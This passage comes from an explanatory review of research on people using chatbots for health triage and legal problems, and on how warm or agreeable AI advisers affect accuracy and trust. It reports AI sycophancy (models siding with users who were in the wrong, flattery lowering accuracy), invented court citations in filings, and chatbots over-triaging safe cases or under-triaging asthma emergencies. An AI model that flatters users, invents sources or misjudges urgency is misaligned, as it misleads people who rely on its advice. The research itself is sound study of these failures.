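The 64 answers in the last row concern only two illnesses, though the result made the news because it seemed to mean that ChatGPT Health missed half of all emergencies. Of the 33 answers that were not urgent enough, 28 were about a patient with worsening asthma and 5 about a patient with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. The researchers also tried four emergencies that were more obvious: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health told the patient to go to the emergency department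 in all 128 answers about these. The meningitis patient had a headache, fever and stiff neck, so ChatGPT Health recognised a case rather like the one GPT-4o had treated as a migraine, at least when a doctor wrote the description.

ChatGPT Health was too cautious in 24.8% of the cases with a single correct level of care and not cautious enough in 9.0%. When a patient could safely stay at home and gave only symptoms and history, it recommended more care than necessary 95% of the time. Too much caution may be the safer mistake, but people can learn to ignore the chatbot after repeated false alarms.

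Some details that should have made little difference changed how ChatGPT Health responded. For one patient who had suicidal thoughts and had identified a method, it displayed a crisis message in all 16 conversations that gave only symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 that also included vital signs and laboratory results.

OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect how people typically use the product, according to Pulse, a British magazine for doctors. The researchers had required ChatGPT Health to choose one of four letters, even if it would normally ask a question first. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined how much such rules matter by giving the 60 cases to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all released after GPT-4o. They did not test ChatGPT Health itself.

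In the asthma and ketoacidosis cases, 17% of the models' answers in the original format were not urgent enough. When the researchers rewrote the cases as a patient might and let the models answer freely, the figure rose to 50%. When they kept the patient's wording but asked for a single letter, it was 21%. The apparent problem therefore remained when the rules were relaxed, though OpenAI's objection might lead one to expect it to disappear. But every free-text answer counted as a failure was classed as advice to see a doctor within 24–48 hours. In the cases that gave only symptoms, the models typically told the patient to be seen the same day, and to go to the emergency department if certain signs appeared. A doctor who reviewed 23 answers from across the test rated 20 as safe, and did not agree that the asthma patient necessarily needed the emergency department.

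The original test therefore gives no reliable estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies. Fraile Navarro and colleagues' figures don't either, because they are based on four versions of two illnesses and on messages that nobody sent while ill.

In 60% of the free-text answers in their study, the recommendation depended on something the model didn't know, such as whether the patient's glucose was above 250. This can be good medicine, but it leaves more for the user to do. A person with diabetes has to take a reading, remember the threshold and go to hospital if the number is too high. *CARE-Bench*, which proposes a new test of triage advice, criticises a reply to a dizzy user for a similar reason. The user only needed to answer a question about other symptoms, but the chatbot put that question at the end of a long reply. Many participants in the trial failed to pick out a correct condition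 from a list of two or three, so advice with several branches may be hard for them to follow, although neither of these newer studies tested this.

A chatbot could avoid missing emergencies by treating everything as urgent. In one part of *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), GPT-5 recognised all 28 emergencies but assigned the right level of urgency to only 45.5% of the 112 messages. When it was wrong, it tended to overstate the urgency. Newer models might therefore do better than GPT-4o with the first headache message but still be poor at telling people when they can stay at home.

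### Letting the chatbot ask the questions

More promisingly, chatbots have begun to ask for information that users leave out. OpenAI told the reporters behind The Star's article that its current ChatGPT models were about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question as the earlier version. The best evidence that this helps comes from *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a Google study that randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to one of five chatbots built on Gemini. Participants described their own symptoms rather than scripted ones. One chatbot let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do, and the other four interviewed the user before giving a final list of possible diagnoses.

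The researchers checked these lists against diagnoses that participants reported receiving from a clinician. On average, the interviewing chatbots were 27.6% more accurate than the one that let the user lead. Two of them asked the standard questions that doctors learn to ask, and their top five suggestions included the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time. The rate for the two that chose their own questions was 72.1%, which was not significantly different, so whether a chatbot asks questions seems to matter more than which questions it asks.

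Breda and colleagues also found that the chatbots' lists were more accurate than those of clinicians who read the same conversations. This does not mean that the chatbots were better than a visit to a doctor, because these clinicians could not ask their own questions or examine anyone. The study also judged accuracy against diagnoses that participants reported themselves, and only 1,228 of the 13,917 reported one. It shows that interviewing users can recover much of what they leave out, but its main limit as evidence about reliance is that it did not measure whether users then choose the right suggestion from a list of five.

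Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* describes a small test of another Google chatbot in an ordinary clinic. In the test, 98 patients in Boston talked to the chatbot up to five days before an appointment, and its suggestions matched the eventual diagnosis in more than half of cases. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that doctors watched every conversation and never had to stop one on the safety grounds they had set in advance, although up to six conversations needed a correction or an addition from a doctor. The researchers did not compare these patients with others who had no chatbot. All of the patients already had an appointment, so the test provides little evidence about people deciding whether to make one.

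The Boston doctors also received a transcript before the appointment, so they could correct anything the patient had misunderstood. In ordinary use, the doctor may not know that the patient used a chatbot. *Generative AI use before medical visits* (Wójcik, Rulkiewicz and Domienik-Karłowicz, 2026) surveyed 1,044 Polish adults recruited through social media. Of the 519 who had used AI before a medical visit, 82.5% answered "No" when asked whether they had told their physician. Some may never have gone to the appointment, so this figure may overstate how many patients hide their AI use. But among those who answered "No" and had not skipped a visit because of AI, 86% gave fear of a negative reaction as a reason.

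Some evidence suggests that AI can improve decisions about care. Cotte and colleagues studied what patients intended to do, and what care they actually sought, after using an AI symptom-assessment platform (summarised by Xi, 2026, for the medical news site 2 Minute Medicine). The patients became less uncertain and used health services more appropriately. The result may not apply to general-purpose chatbots, because the platform was designed specifically to assess symptoms.

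In interviews for *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026), some anxious users said that AI had calmed them after web searches had led them to imagine the worst, and some who tended to avoid doctors said that it had persuaded them to see one. A good adviser should have these effects, but someone whom a chatbot has wrongly reassured will also feel calmer, and the interviews could not show whether the reassurance was justified.

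Health products are also gaining access to information that users forget to give. In July 2026, OpenAI began letting US users connect their medical records and Apple Health data to ChatGPT (*Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026). These records may list a blood thinner that the patient didn't think to mention, but the chatbot still has to ask whether tonight's headache came on suddenly.

### A documented poisoning

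Experiments with imaginary symptoms cannot harm their participants, so evidence of injury has to come from individual cases. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes one of the best documented. A 60-year-old man came to a hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had read about the dangers of table salt (sodium chloride) and wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he had replaced his salt for three months with sodium bromide he bought online. Bromide is toxic when it builds up in the body. He developed paranoia and hallucinations and spent three weeks in hospital.

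The man had asked about diet, not symptoms, but the consultation may have failed in a similar way. His doctors never saw his conversation with ChatGPT. When they asked an older version, ChatGPT 3.5, what could replace chloride, its suggestions included bromide. It noted that the context mattered but did not ask why they wanted to know or give a specific health warning. Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning. If the man received a similar reply, he may have relied for months on a correct answer to a question he had not meant to ask.

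A single case like this can show that an injury is possible and suggest how it happened, but it cannot show that the man would have been safe without ChatGPT. He was already looking for a way to avoid chloride and might have found the same idea elsewhere. A single case also cannot show how common such injuries are. Science News reports that ChatGPT receives more than 40 million healthcare questions a day. If one in a million led to a serious injury, there would be about 40 injuries a day, and one published case is not enough to determine whether the true rate is higher or lower.

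Case reports are also a biased sample of what goes wrong. Bromide poisoning is rare enough to be worth publishing, and a blood test can confirm it. If someone with a brain haemorrhage goes to bed because a chatbot suggested a migraine, the hospital may record only that the patient arrived too late. Doctors are also unlikely to write up a patient who arrived in time because a chatbot advised going to hospital.

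## What happens when people take legal problems to a chatbot

Legal answers differ from place to place, and they change over time as legislatures and courts revise the rules. A sudden, severe headache calls for the same response in Glasgow as in London, but the time limit for suing over a broken contract is usually five years in Scotland and six in England and Wales.

A small mistake about either can have serious consequences. A homeowner in Glasgow who relies on the English limit and sues in the sixth year may lose the whole claim, even if it was strong. The other side benefits from such mistakes, so its lawyer has every reason to look for a missed deadline, the wrong statute or a careless admission, and to point it out to the court.

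Participants in Bean and colleagues' medical trial often left out important symptoms. People with legal problems have the same difficulty, and sometimes they have never heard of the decisive fact.

### From a question to a court claim

In September 2025, the British consumer group Which? put 40 questions to six AI tools and had its experts mark the answers. One question was about a person's rights when a builder does poor work or keeps a deposit. Google's Gemini advised withholding money if the job went wrong. Which? advises against this because it can leave the dispute deadlocked and may put the customer in breach of contract.

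Imagine a homeowner who has agreed to pay in three stages and refuses to make the second payment because the brickwork is uneven. Her right to do this depends on the terms of her contract and on how bad the work is, but her question to the chatbot mentioned neither. At her request, the chatbot then writes a firm letter telling the builder that she is withholding the money. If she had no right to withhold it, the builder now has a claim against her and can use the letter as evidence. She then asks how to sue. Gemini's answer did not suggest getting legal advice before going to the small claims court, so she might first learn of the problem from the builder's defence.

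Each step follows sensibly from the one before, but the chatbot should first have asked where the house was, what the contract said about payment and when the work was done.

Which? also asked about broadband that is slower than promised. Some British providers have signed a voluntary code that lets customers leave without penalty if speeds stay too low. ChatGPT, Meta AI and Google's AI Overviews all missed that other providers have not signed it, and Meta AI and AI Overviews wrongly suggested that customers could leave any contract. A customer who doesn't know the code exists cannot tell the chatbot whether their provider has signed it.

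Developers have since released better models, but long legal tasks remain difficult even for these. In an October 2026 test cited in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026), the leading model fully passed only about a quarter of the tasks in a benchmark of complex legal work. Passing a task in full is a demanding standard, and the test doesn't measure how often today's chatbots would get the builder question wrong.

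### Whether an opponent can read the conversation

Users could avoid some of these mistakes by telling the chatbot everything, but that creates a record. In the United States, *attorney-client privilege* normally prevents an opponent from obtaining confidential conversations with a lawyer about legal advice, and the *work-product doctrine* protects material prepared for litigation. In 2026, American courts began to rule on whether either protection covers conversations with a chatbot.

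In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) held that neither attorney-client privilege nor the work-product doctrine protected a defendant's exchanges with Claude. Bradley Heppner, an executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, already knew he was under investigation when he used Claude to write reports on how he might defend himself. His lawyers had not asked him to do this. Federal agents who searched his home seized about 31 documents recording the exchanges.

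Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, rejected Heppner's claim of attorney-client privilege for three reasons. First, Claude is not a lawyer. Second, the exchanges were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on them and disclose them to others, including regulators. Third, Heppner was not seeking legal advice from Claude, which disclaims giving any, though Rakoff thought this point was less clear-cut. The work-product claim failed because the lawyers had not requested the reports and the reports did not reflect their strategy at the time.

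Rakoff also held that if Heppner had typed privileged information from his lawyers into the chatbot, he had given up the privilege. By this reasoning, someone who pastes a lawyer's email into a chatbot to have it explained could lose protection for the email.

Courts have been more protective of people without lawyers. On the day Rakoff announced his decision, a federal court in Michigan refused to make a self-represented plaintiff hand over material about her use of ChatGPT. According to Crowell & Moring's *Crowell Tracker of Court Rulings on Legal Privilege and Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2026), the court reasoned that people waive work-product protection only by disclosing material to an adversary, or in a way that makes it likely to reach one, and that ChatGPT is "a tool, not a person". A Colorado court took a similar view in March, although it ordered the plaintiff to name the AI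 tool he had used. *AI Discovery After Heppner* (Gregg and Clinton, 2026) describes a June ruling in which a New York state court blocked a subpoena to OpenAI for a self-represented defendant's prompts.

The Colorado court distinguished Heppner's case partly because a self-represented person is both party and advocate. Oddly, this means a person who has a lawyer but consults a chatbot alone may have less protection than a person with no lawyer.

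These are all trial court decisions, which other courts need not follow. The three favourable rulings also relied on the work-product doctrine, so they may not help someone who asked a chatbot about a builder before expecting a lawsuit. Rakoff suggested that the answer might differ if a lawyer had told the client to use the chatbot. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) adds that his ruling did not settle what happens with a non-public AI tool or a different privacy policy.

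### How people judge legal advice from AI

People seem cautiously favourable to legal AI, though they worry more about its errors than about what they might fail to tell it. Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 488 German adults in June 2025 for *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*. Participants read a story in which a landlord and a tenant each consult an AI about their rights, fail to agree, and go to a court where another AI mediates without a human judge.

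Participants then rated how far they agreed that the benefits outweighed the risks, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.29 for consultation and 3.28 for mediation, both just above the midpoint. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, classes mediation as high-risk but not consultation.

When participants described the risks of consulting an AI in their own words, they most often mentioned errors, followed by gaps in its knowledge of the law and the lack of a human element. Fewer than 5% of answers mentioned that the AI gets only one side's account. The benefit participants mentioned most often was help with documents and procedures, followed by savings in time and money.

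In the survey, people who thought AI recommendations were fair and trustworthy were more likely to think the benefits outweighed the risks. How much they said they knew about AI, how often they used it and whether they thought German courts were fair made no significant difference. All the factors together explained only about 11% of the variation in people's views.

In *A survey of lay people's willingness to generate legal advice* (2024), Seabrooke, Schneiders and colleagues found that people saw more value in language models for tenancy and tax law than for divorce or civil disputes. Few respondents had yet used one for legal advice.

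*Beyond a Reasonable Doubt?* (2025), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, tested whether warnings or advertising change how people respond to a chatbot's legal advice. Before the experiment, 21% of its more than 900 participants said they had already used a chatbot for legal advice. The vast majority of these users had found the advice credible and acted on it.

The experiment randomly assigned participants to see a weak, medium or strong warning, a marketing claim about GPT-4's performance on the bar exam, or neither. They read a legal scenario, said what they would do, discussed it with a chatbot and rated its advice. The marketing claim did not significantly raise trust, and the warnings did not significantly reduce trust in the chatbot or reliance on it. The stronger warnings did show a modest but inconclusive effect, and with fewer than 200 people in a typical group, the experiment could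 easily have missed a small one. The results are therefore stronger evidence against a large effect from a single notice than against any effect at all.

### Invented cases in court papers

A chatbot can invent a court case and give it a plausible name, court and date. Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on such material, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. At the start of June 2026 it contained 1,058 American decisions, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). By 10 October it contained 1,492 American decisions and 2,184 worldwide, according to the legal software company Vaquill.

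These counts include only what judges noticed and wrote about, so they do not show how often AI-written papers contain invented cases. The total would rise if judges checked citations more carefully, even if people were making no more mistakes.

About 60% of the American cases in June involved people representing themselves, and about 40% involved lawyers. Legal training doesn't prevent the mistake if the lawyer skips checking the citations. Laypeople can look up a citation too, but they find it much harder to tell whether a real case supports the argument.

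Few self-represented people seem to have paid a fine for AI errors. Bloomberg Law's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* used Charlotin's database and found at least 24 in the United States who received monetary sanctions between mid-2023 and early 2026. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) found that New York state judges dealt with false AI-generated material in at least 13 cases over a year, six of them involving self-represented people, but did not impose large fines on non-lawyers. Even without a fine, relying on an invented case can hurt self-represented people, because their argument loses that support once the other side looks the case up.

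### Whether AI-written claims succeed

For about two decades, roughly 11% of civil cases in US federal courts, excluding those brought by prisoners, had a party without a lawyer. Shah and Levy (2026) report in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* that this share reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. They also ran an AI detector on 200 complaints from each year, including some by lawyers. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022 and 18% of those from early 2026.

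Zhang and colleagues used prisoners' petitions as a comparison, a reasonable choice because prisoners generally have little access to chatbots. Across 89 federal districts, self-representation rose by 6.6 percentage points more in other cases than in prisoners' petitions, or 5.7 points after allowing for an earlier upward trend. The timing, the comparison and the detector's results all suggest that chatbots contributed to the rise, although something else could have affected the two groups differently.

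In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) examined how such cases end. Cohen-Sasson could not observe who had used AI, and instead flagged complaints with unusually even sentence lengths, varied wording and vocabulary typical of AI. The main comparison covered civil rights and certain other statutory claims that self-represented people wrote without a court form.

| Complaints filed after ChatGPT's release | Flagged as AI-like | Not flagged |
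|---|---|---|
| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.01 | 4.40 |
| Filed by someone not seen earlier in the sample | 79.4% | 70.2% |
| Dismissed, among finished cases | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Won by the plaintiff, among cases with a clear judgment | 6.4% | 8.4% |

The flagged complaints looked more like a lawyer's work but were dismissed more often. We can learn very little from the win rates, because 6.4% is three wins out of 47. People without lawyers rarely won judgments even before chatbots. The ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets* cites a study in which self-represented plaintiffs lost 96% of the time between 1998 and 2017.

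The higher dismissal rate does not show that AI made anyone's complaint worse. People with weaker claims may be more likely to use a chatbot, perhaps because no lawyer would take the case. The flagged group also contained more apparent newcomers, and many recent cases are still open. Some complaints written before ChatGPT met the threshold, so the flagged group probably includes people who did not use AI.

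Shah and Levy avoid having to identify AI users by comparing all self-represented cases before and after chatbots arrived. Among those that ended within 180 days, the share dismissed by a judge rose from about 60% to 63%, and the share settled rose from about 20% to 23%. If chatbots had mainly brought in hopeless claims, dismissals should have risen more.

The totals changed far more than the shares. Settlements in these cases rose from about 390 a quarter to over 900, and dismissals rose from about 1,200 to over 2,500, or roughly five extra dismissals for every two extra settlements. The figures do not show what the settlements were worth or what the dismissed cases cost either side.

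### When the alternative is no advice

The argument for legal chatbots is strongest for people who would otherwise do nothing. Zhang and colleagues set out the choice as a comparison of three expected payoffs:

- hiring a lawyer: *π*<sub>L</sub>*v* − *p*
- going to court alone: *π*<sub>S</sub>*v* − (1 − *a*)*d*
- dropping the matter: 0

Here *v* is the value of the claim, *π*<sub>L</sub> and *π*<sub>S</sub> are the chances of success with and without a lawyer, *p* is the lawyer's fee, *d* is the time and effort needed to draft the papers, and *a* is the share of that effort that AI saves.

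Suppose a lawyer charges £3,000 and wins 60% of the time, while someone acting alone wins 30% of the time and puts in £600 worth of effort. A chatbot reduces that person's effort to £150 and leaves their chance of winning at 30%.

| Value of claim | With a lawyer | Alone, no chatbot | Alone, with a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1,000 | −£2,400 | −£300 | £150 |
| £4,000 | −£600 | £600 | £1,050 |
| £9,000 | £2,400 | £2,100 | £2,550 |

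With a chatbot, the person with the £1,000 claim finds it worth pursuing instead of dropping it, while the person with the £9,000 claim goes without the lawyer they would have hired. The federal data fit the first case better, because the number of cases brought with lawyers did not fall noticeably as self-represented cases increased. But some people may have given up lawyers while others hired them, leaving the total about the same. Bloomberg Law describes a lawsuit against OpenAI in which an insurer alleges that ChatGPT convinced a woman to fire her lawyer and reopen a disability settlement.

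The benefit depends on people judging their chances realistically. If the person with the £1,000 claim has a 5% chance of winning but the chatbot makes it sound like 30%, they will expect to gain £150 on average by going to court when they would actually lose £100. Cheaper drafting makes this mistake easier to make, and the other side has to pay to defend the case.

Cohen-Sasson points out, though, that being heard by a court has value even for people who lose, and that if win rates hold steady, more filings mean more wins in total. In Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, one litigant who speaks English as a second language and has no legal training called AI "a game changer" for people in that position.

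The poorest people may not be benefiting most. Courts waive the filing fee for people who cannot afford it, and Cohen-Sasson found that the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9% after chatbots arrived. Total filings rose by more than half, so the number of people with waivers probably still grew, but more slowly than the number without.

The federal figures are also a poor guide to what happens to a tenant facing eviction or a person sued over a debt. Almost all of the increase came from people starting cases, while the number of self-represented defendants fell slightly. The figures leave out state and local courts, which handle over 90% of American civil cases. A defendant cannot drop the case, so even a chatbot that only explained the deadline for replying could be much better than no advice.

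Court records leave out everyone who settled privately, gave up or never knew they had a claim, so they cannot show how much better or worse off people are with a chatbot. Researchers could measure this by giving chatbot access to a random subset of people with similar disputes and following the whole group, whether or not they went to court. Ideally, researchers would also record what other help people used, since most people who take a dispute to a chatbot also consult other sources.

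## How a warm or agreeable adviser affects accuracy and trust

A tenant facing eviction is likely to be frightened and short of legal advice, and many chatbots reply to frightened people sympathetically. *Warmth* is how much a model's wording leads users to infer friendliness and good intentions. It could do harm by making the model's answers less accurate or by making users more willing to accept whatever they are told. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Warmth and sycophancy often appear together, but each can occur without the other. A doctor can kindly tell a patient that they are mistaken, and a chatbot can endorse a mistake in flat, formal prose.

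### What training for warmth does to a model's answers

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, started with 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT. They had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies with more empathy, informality and validation, while keeping the facts the same. They then retrained five models, including GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama, to produce replies like the rewritten ones.

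The researchers compared the warm models with the originals on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical exam cases. They reworded the medical cases to sound like a user asking about a relative. The warm models had a higher error rate on all four sets of questions, by 7.4 percentage points on average and 8.6 on the medical questions.

The paper's abstract reports increases of 10 to 30 points. The researchers also added personal statements and wrong beliefs to the questions, so increases that large probably come from messages with these additions and from particular models.

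| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question only | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the chatbot, or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Happiness, sadness or anger | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A wrong belief | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The sadness result matters most here, since people who ask about symptoms or disputes are often upset. A developer could easily miss the problem, because the warm models scored about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model scored lower on general knowledge.

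Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people often soften or withhold unwelcome truths to protect a relationship. This may explain why a model would become less accurate after training on warmer replies whose facts had not changed. If warm language and a reluctance to contradict go together in the text that models learn from, training a model to be warmer may also make it more reluctant to contradict people. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it.

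### Whether warmth or retraining is to blame

Retraining a model can damage its existing abilities, whatever the new material is like. To check for this, Ibrahim and colleagues retrained three of the five models on the same conversations, with the replies rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so retraining on these conversations does not necessarily make a model much less accurate. The warm models also gave shorter replies, but adjusting for length reduced their average increase in errors only from 7.4 points to 7.0.

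The cold models are a good but imperfect control. Being direct and concise may itself improve accuracy, and if it does, the accuracy gap between the warm and cold models is larger than the harm done by warmth.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, added the missing comparison by also training models on replies with their original tone. They used three models and 15,870 conversations from the same source. On a multiple-choice medical exam, the models trained on the unchanged replies lost 2, 3 and 10 points, and those trained on warm replies lost 3, 4 and 9. Making the replies warm therefore added almost nothing to the loss in accuracy.

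The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models also lost little accuracy on a multiple-choice test. They became less accurate when they had to answer in their own words, especially when users were sad or mistaken. But question format cannot explain the whole disagreement, because Shi and colleagues found no consistent penalty on open-ended trivia. Two of their warm models scored 4 points lower than the models trained on unchanged replies, and the third scored 9 points higher.

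Developers can also make a model warmer by instructing it to be warm, which rules out retraining as the cause of any errors. When Shi and colleagues did this, GPT-4o-mini's trivia score fell from 73% to 62%, and a small Llama model's medical reasoning score fell from 43% to 22%. The same instruction raised the Llama model's mathematics score from 39% to 65%, perhaps because a detailed prompt also helped it to reason. Ibrahim and colleagues found that warm instructions also tended to reduce accuracy, but less than retraining did and less consistently.

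Warmth can therefore make a model less accurate, but the effect varies so much between models and tasks that the 7.4-point figure is a poor prediction for any particular chatbot. The companies behind the main chatbots use more elaborate training than these experiments did, and can test for a loss of accuracy before release.

### Whether people follow a warm chatbot more

To measure how a chatbot's warmth affects users, researchers have to change its tone while keeping its facts the same. In Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne's *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 199 people answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. A chatbot built on GPT-4.1 showed them an answer to each question, three right and three wrong. Some participants saw the answers in a neutral tone, while others saw the same answers with emojis, the opening "Amazing question!"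 and an offer to discuss the topic further. Everyone could question the chatbot, search the web or consult another AI tool, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

Warmth roughly doubled the odds that a participant would agree with a wrong answer. For example, someone with a 40% chance of agreeing with a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot would have about a 58% chance of agreeing with it from the warm one.

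Yazan and colleagues stress that this effect was statistically significant only when the chatbot was wrong. But the estimated effect for right answers was almost as large and narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.057, against 0.030 for wrong answers). The simplest reading is that warmth made people somewhat more likely to agree with the chatbot whether or not it was right. If so, a warm tone would help or harm people depending on whether their adviser is usually right, and it would not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

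Participants who saw warm wrong answers did not score significantly worse on those questions. This is partly because each question had four options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one.

Warmth also made no significant difference to whether people checked. Most participants either always checked or never did. Eighty-two opened at least one ordinary web page for every question, and 63 opened none. People who trusted chatbots in general were less likely to look elsewhere and more likely to ask the same chatbot further questions. Pyae's survey found no link between trusting a chatbot and claiming to double-check it, but records of what people opened are better evidence than what they say they do. However, Yazan and colleagues measured trust after the task, so catching the chatbot's mistakes may have lowered the trust that participants reported.

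People who opened more ordinary web pages did not get more answers right, although those who tended to consult other AI tools did better. The researchers had chosen questions on which online sources disagree, so checking was probably harder than for most everyday questions. The difference in tone was also modest. Participants rated even the neutral chatbot's warmth at 4.8 out of 7, compared with 5.7 for the warm one.

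### Advice that takes the user's side

Agreeing with users seems to affect their judgement more than a friendly tone does. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. They chose only posts where the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong. The models took the writer's side 51% of the time on average. The paper compares this with 0% for humans, but that figure is 0% only because of how the posts were chosen.

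The models date from 2025 or earlier. *FIGS* (2026) reports that eight newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, were still often sycophantic when tested over several turns of conversation.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined they had written one of four such posts and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were in the wrong. In the third, they recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. All participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising. The last two columns show the difference in ratings between people whose adviser agreed with them and people whose adviser did not.

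| Conflict | Participants | What else the researchers varied | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined | 804 | Friendly or neutral tone | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined | 801 | Whether the adviser was called a human or an AI | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real | 800 | – | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The advice also affected what participants wrote to the other person in the dispute. When the adviser had disagreed with them, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% when it had agreed.

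A friendly tone made no detectable difference to either rating, so replies that took the user's side were about as influential in a formal tone as in a chatty one. People trusted the adviser less when they were told it was an AI rather than a human, but its advice changed their judgements just as much.

People whose adviser agreed with them rated its replies 9% to 15% higher for quality than people whose adviser disagreed. In the real-conflict experiment, they also said they were 13% more likely to use it again. Their trust in its competence and integrity was 6% to 9% higher. Some of them called it fair or objective, and according to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), they mentioned objectivity about as often as people whose adviser had disagreed with them.

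The experiments had no neutral adviser because, Cheng and colleagues explain, participants often took neutral replies as approval. This makes the results harder to interpret. In the third experiment, the researchers instructed the disagreeing chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the gap may therefore come from harsh criticism making people more apologetic, rather than from agreement making them less so.

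The Korean-language article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes a study in which Hall and Hart had 438 people discuss a relationship problem with a chatbot that validated their views, one that challenged them, or a popular model with no special instructions. People enjoyed the validating chatbot more and were keener to use it again, but those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more and wrote longer replies. The popular model's effects were close to those of the validating chatbot, which suggests that Cheng and colleagues' agreeable adviser was not an unrealistic extreme.

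It is also unclear how many people in the real-conflict experiment received bad advice, because nobody established who had been at fault. Someone whose friend had mistreated them may have been right to feel less need to apologise. Other people had judged the imagined disputes, so those are better evidence that agreement can strengthen a mistaken view.

### Disclosure and attachment

People tell chatbots things they might otherwise tell a friend or keep to themselves. Cheng and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly a third of American teenagers said they had talked to an AI instead of a person about something serious. A warmer chatbot might encourage people to confide in it and become attached to it.

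Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested both effects in a randomised trial with 2,028 UK adults. Participants talked to a version of Llama for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers controlled its behaviour with a *steering vector*, a pattern of numbers that they added to or subtracted from the model's internal calculations. Adding the pattern made the model joke, express emotion and show interest in the user as a friend might, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five settings and to discuss either personal matters or British politics.

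On average, participants rated their comfort in sharing personal information at 68 out of 100. The relationship-seeking settings raised it by only 2.5 points compared with the cold ones. Talking about personal matters instead of politics raised it by 6.7 points, and this difference more than doubled over the month. Most people seem fairly comfortable confiding even in a cold chatbot. However, the trial measured how comfortable people felt, not what they revealed or whether they would have told a person.

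Warmth had a larger effect on attachment. People who used a relationship-seeking chatbot felt more understood by it (by 10 points) and sadder when conversations ended (by 6 points), but did not find it more helpful. At first they found it 11 points more engaging than the cold version, but by the twentieth session only 4 points more. Their sadness at parting grew over the same period. These effects were strongest at a moderate setting, and the most intense version put some people off.

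Conversations with the relationship-seeking chatbot improved people's mood slightly more, but after a month Kirk and colleagues found no benefit to emotional health, loneliness or social connection. People who had discussed personal matters had marginally worse emotional health at the end of the month than those who had discussed politics. The personal group did about as well as a separate group who had talked to the chatbot only once, so the researchers suspect that the personal conversations failed to help rather than caused harm.

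Kirk and colleagues also looked for behavioural signs of attachment by letting participants spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot at the end. Of the participants, 44% did so, but overall they were not significantly more likely to do so with the relationship-seeking versions than with the cold ones. About 23% of participants grew sadder at parting while liking the chatbot less, which the researchers treat as an early sign of dependency. They estimate that relationship-seeking behaviour produces one extra case for every 23 people exposed to it. The trial did not test whether these people had become less able to make decisions without the chatbot.

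### When warmth might be worth some accuracy

The best argument for a warm adviser is that accuracy is wasted on a user who leaves out the decisive symptom. Someone embarrassed about bleeding or heavy drinking might mention it to a sympathetic chatbot and not to a curt one. If the chatbot cannot give the right advice without that detail, warmth improves the result when

*d*<sub>W</sub> × *a*<sub>W</sub> > *d*<sub>N</sub> × *a*<sub>N</sub>

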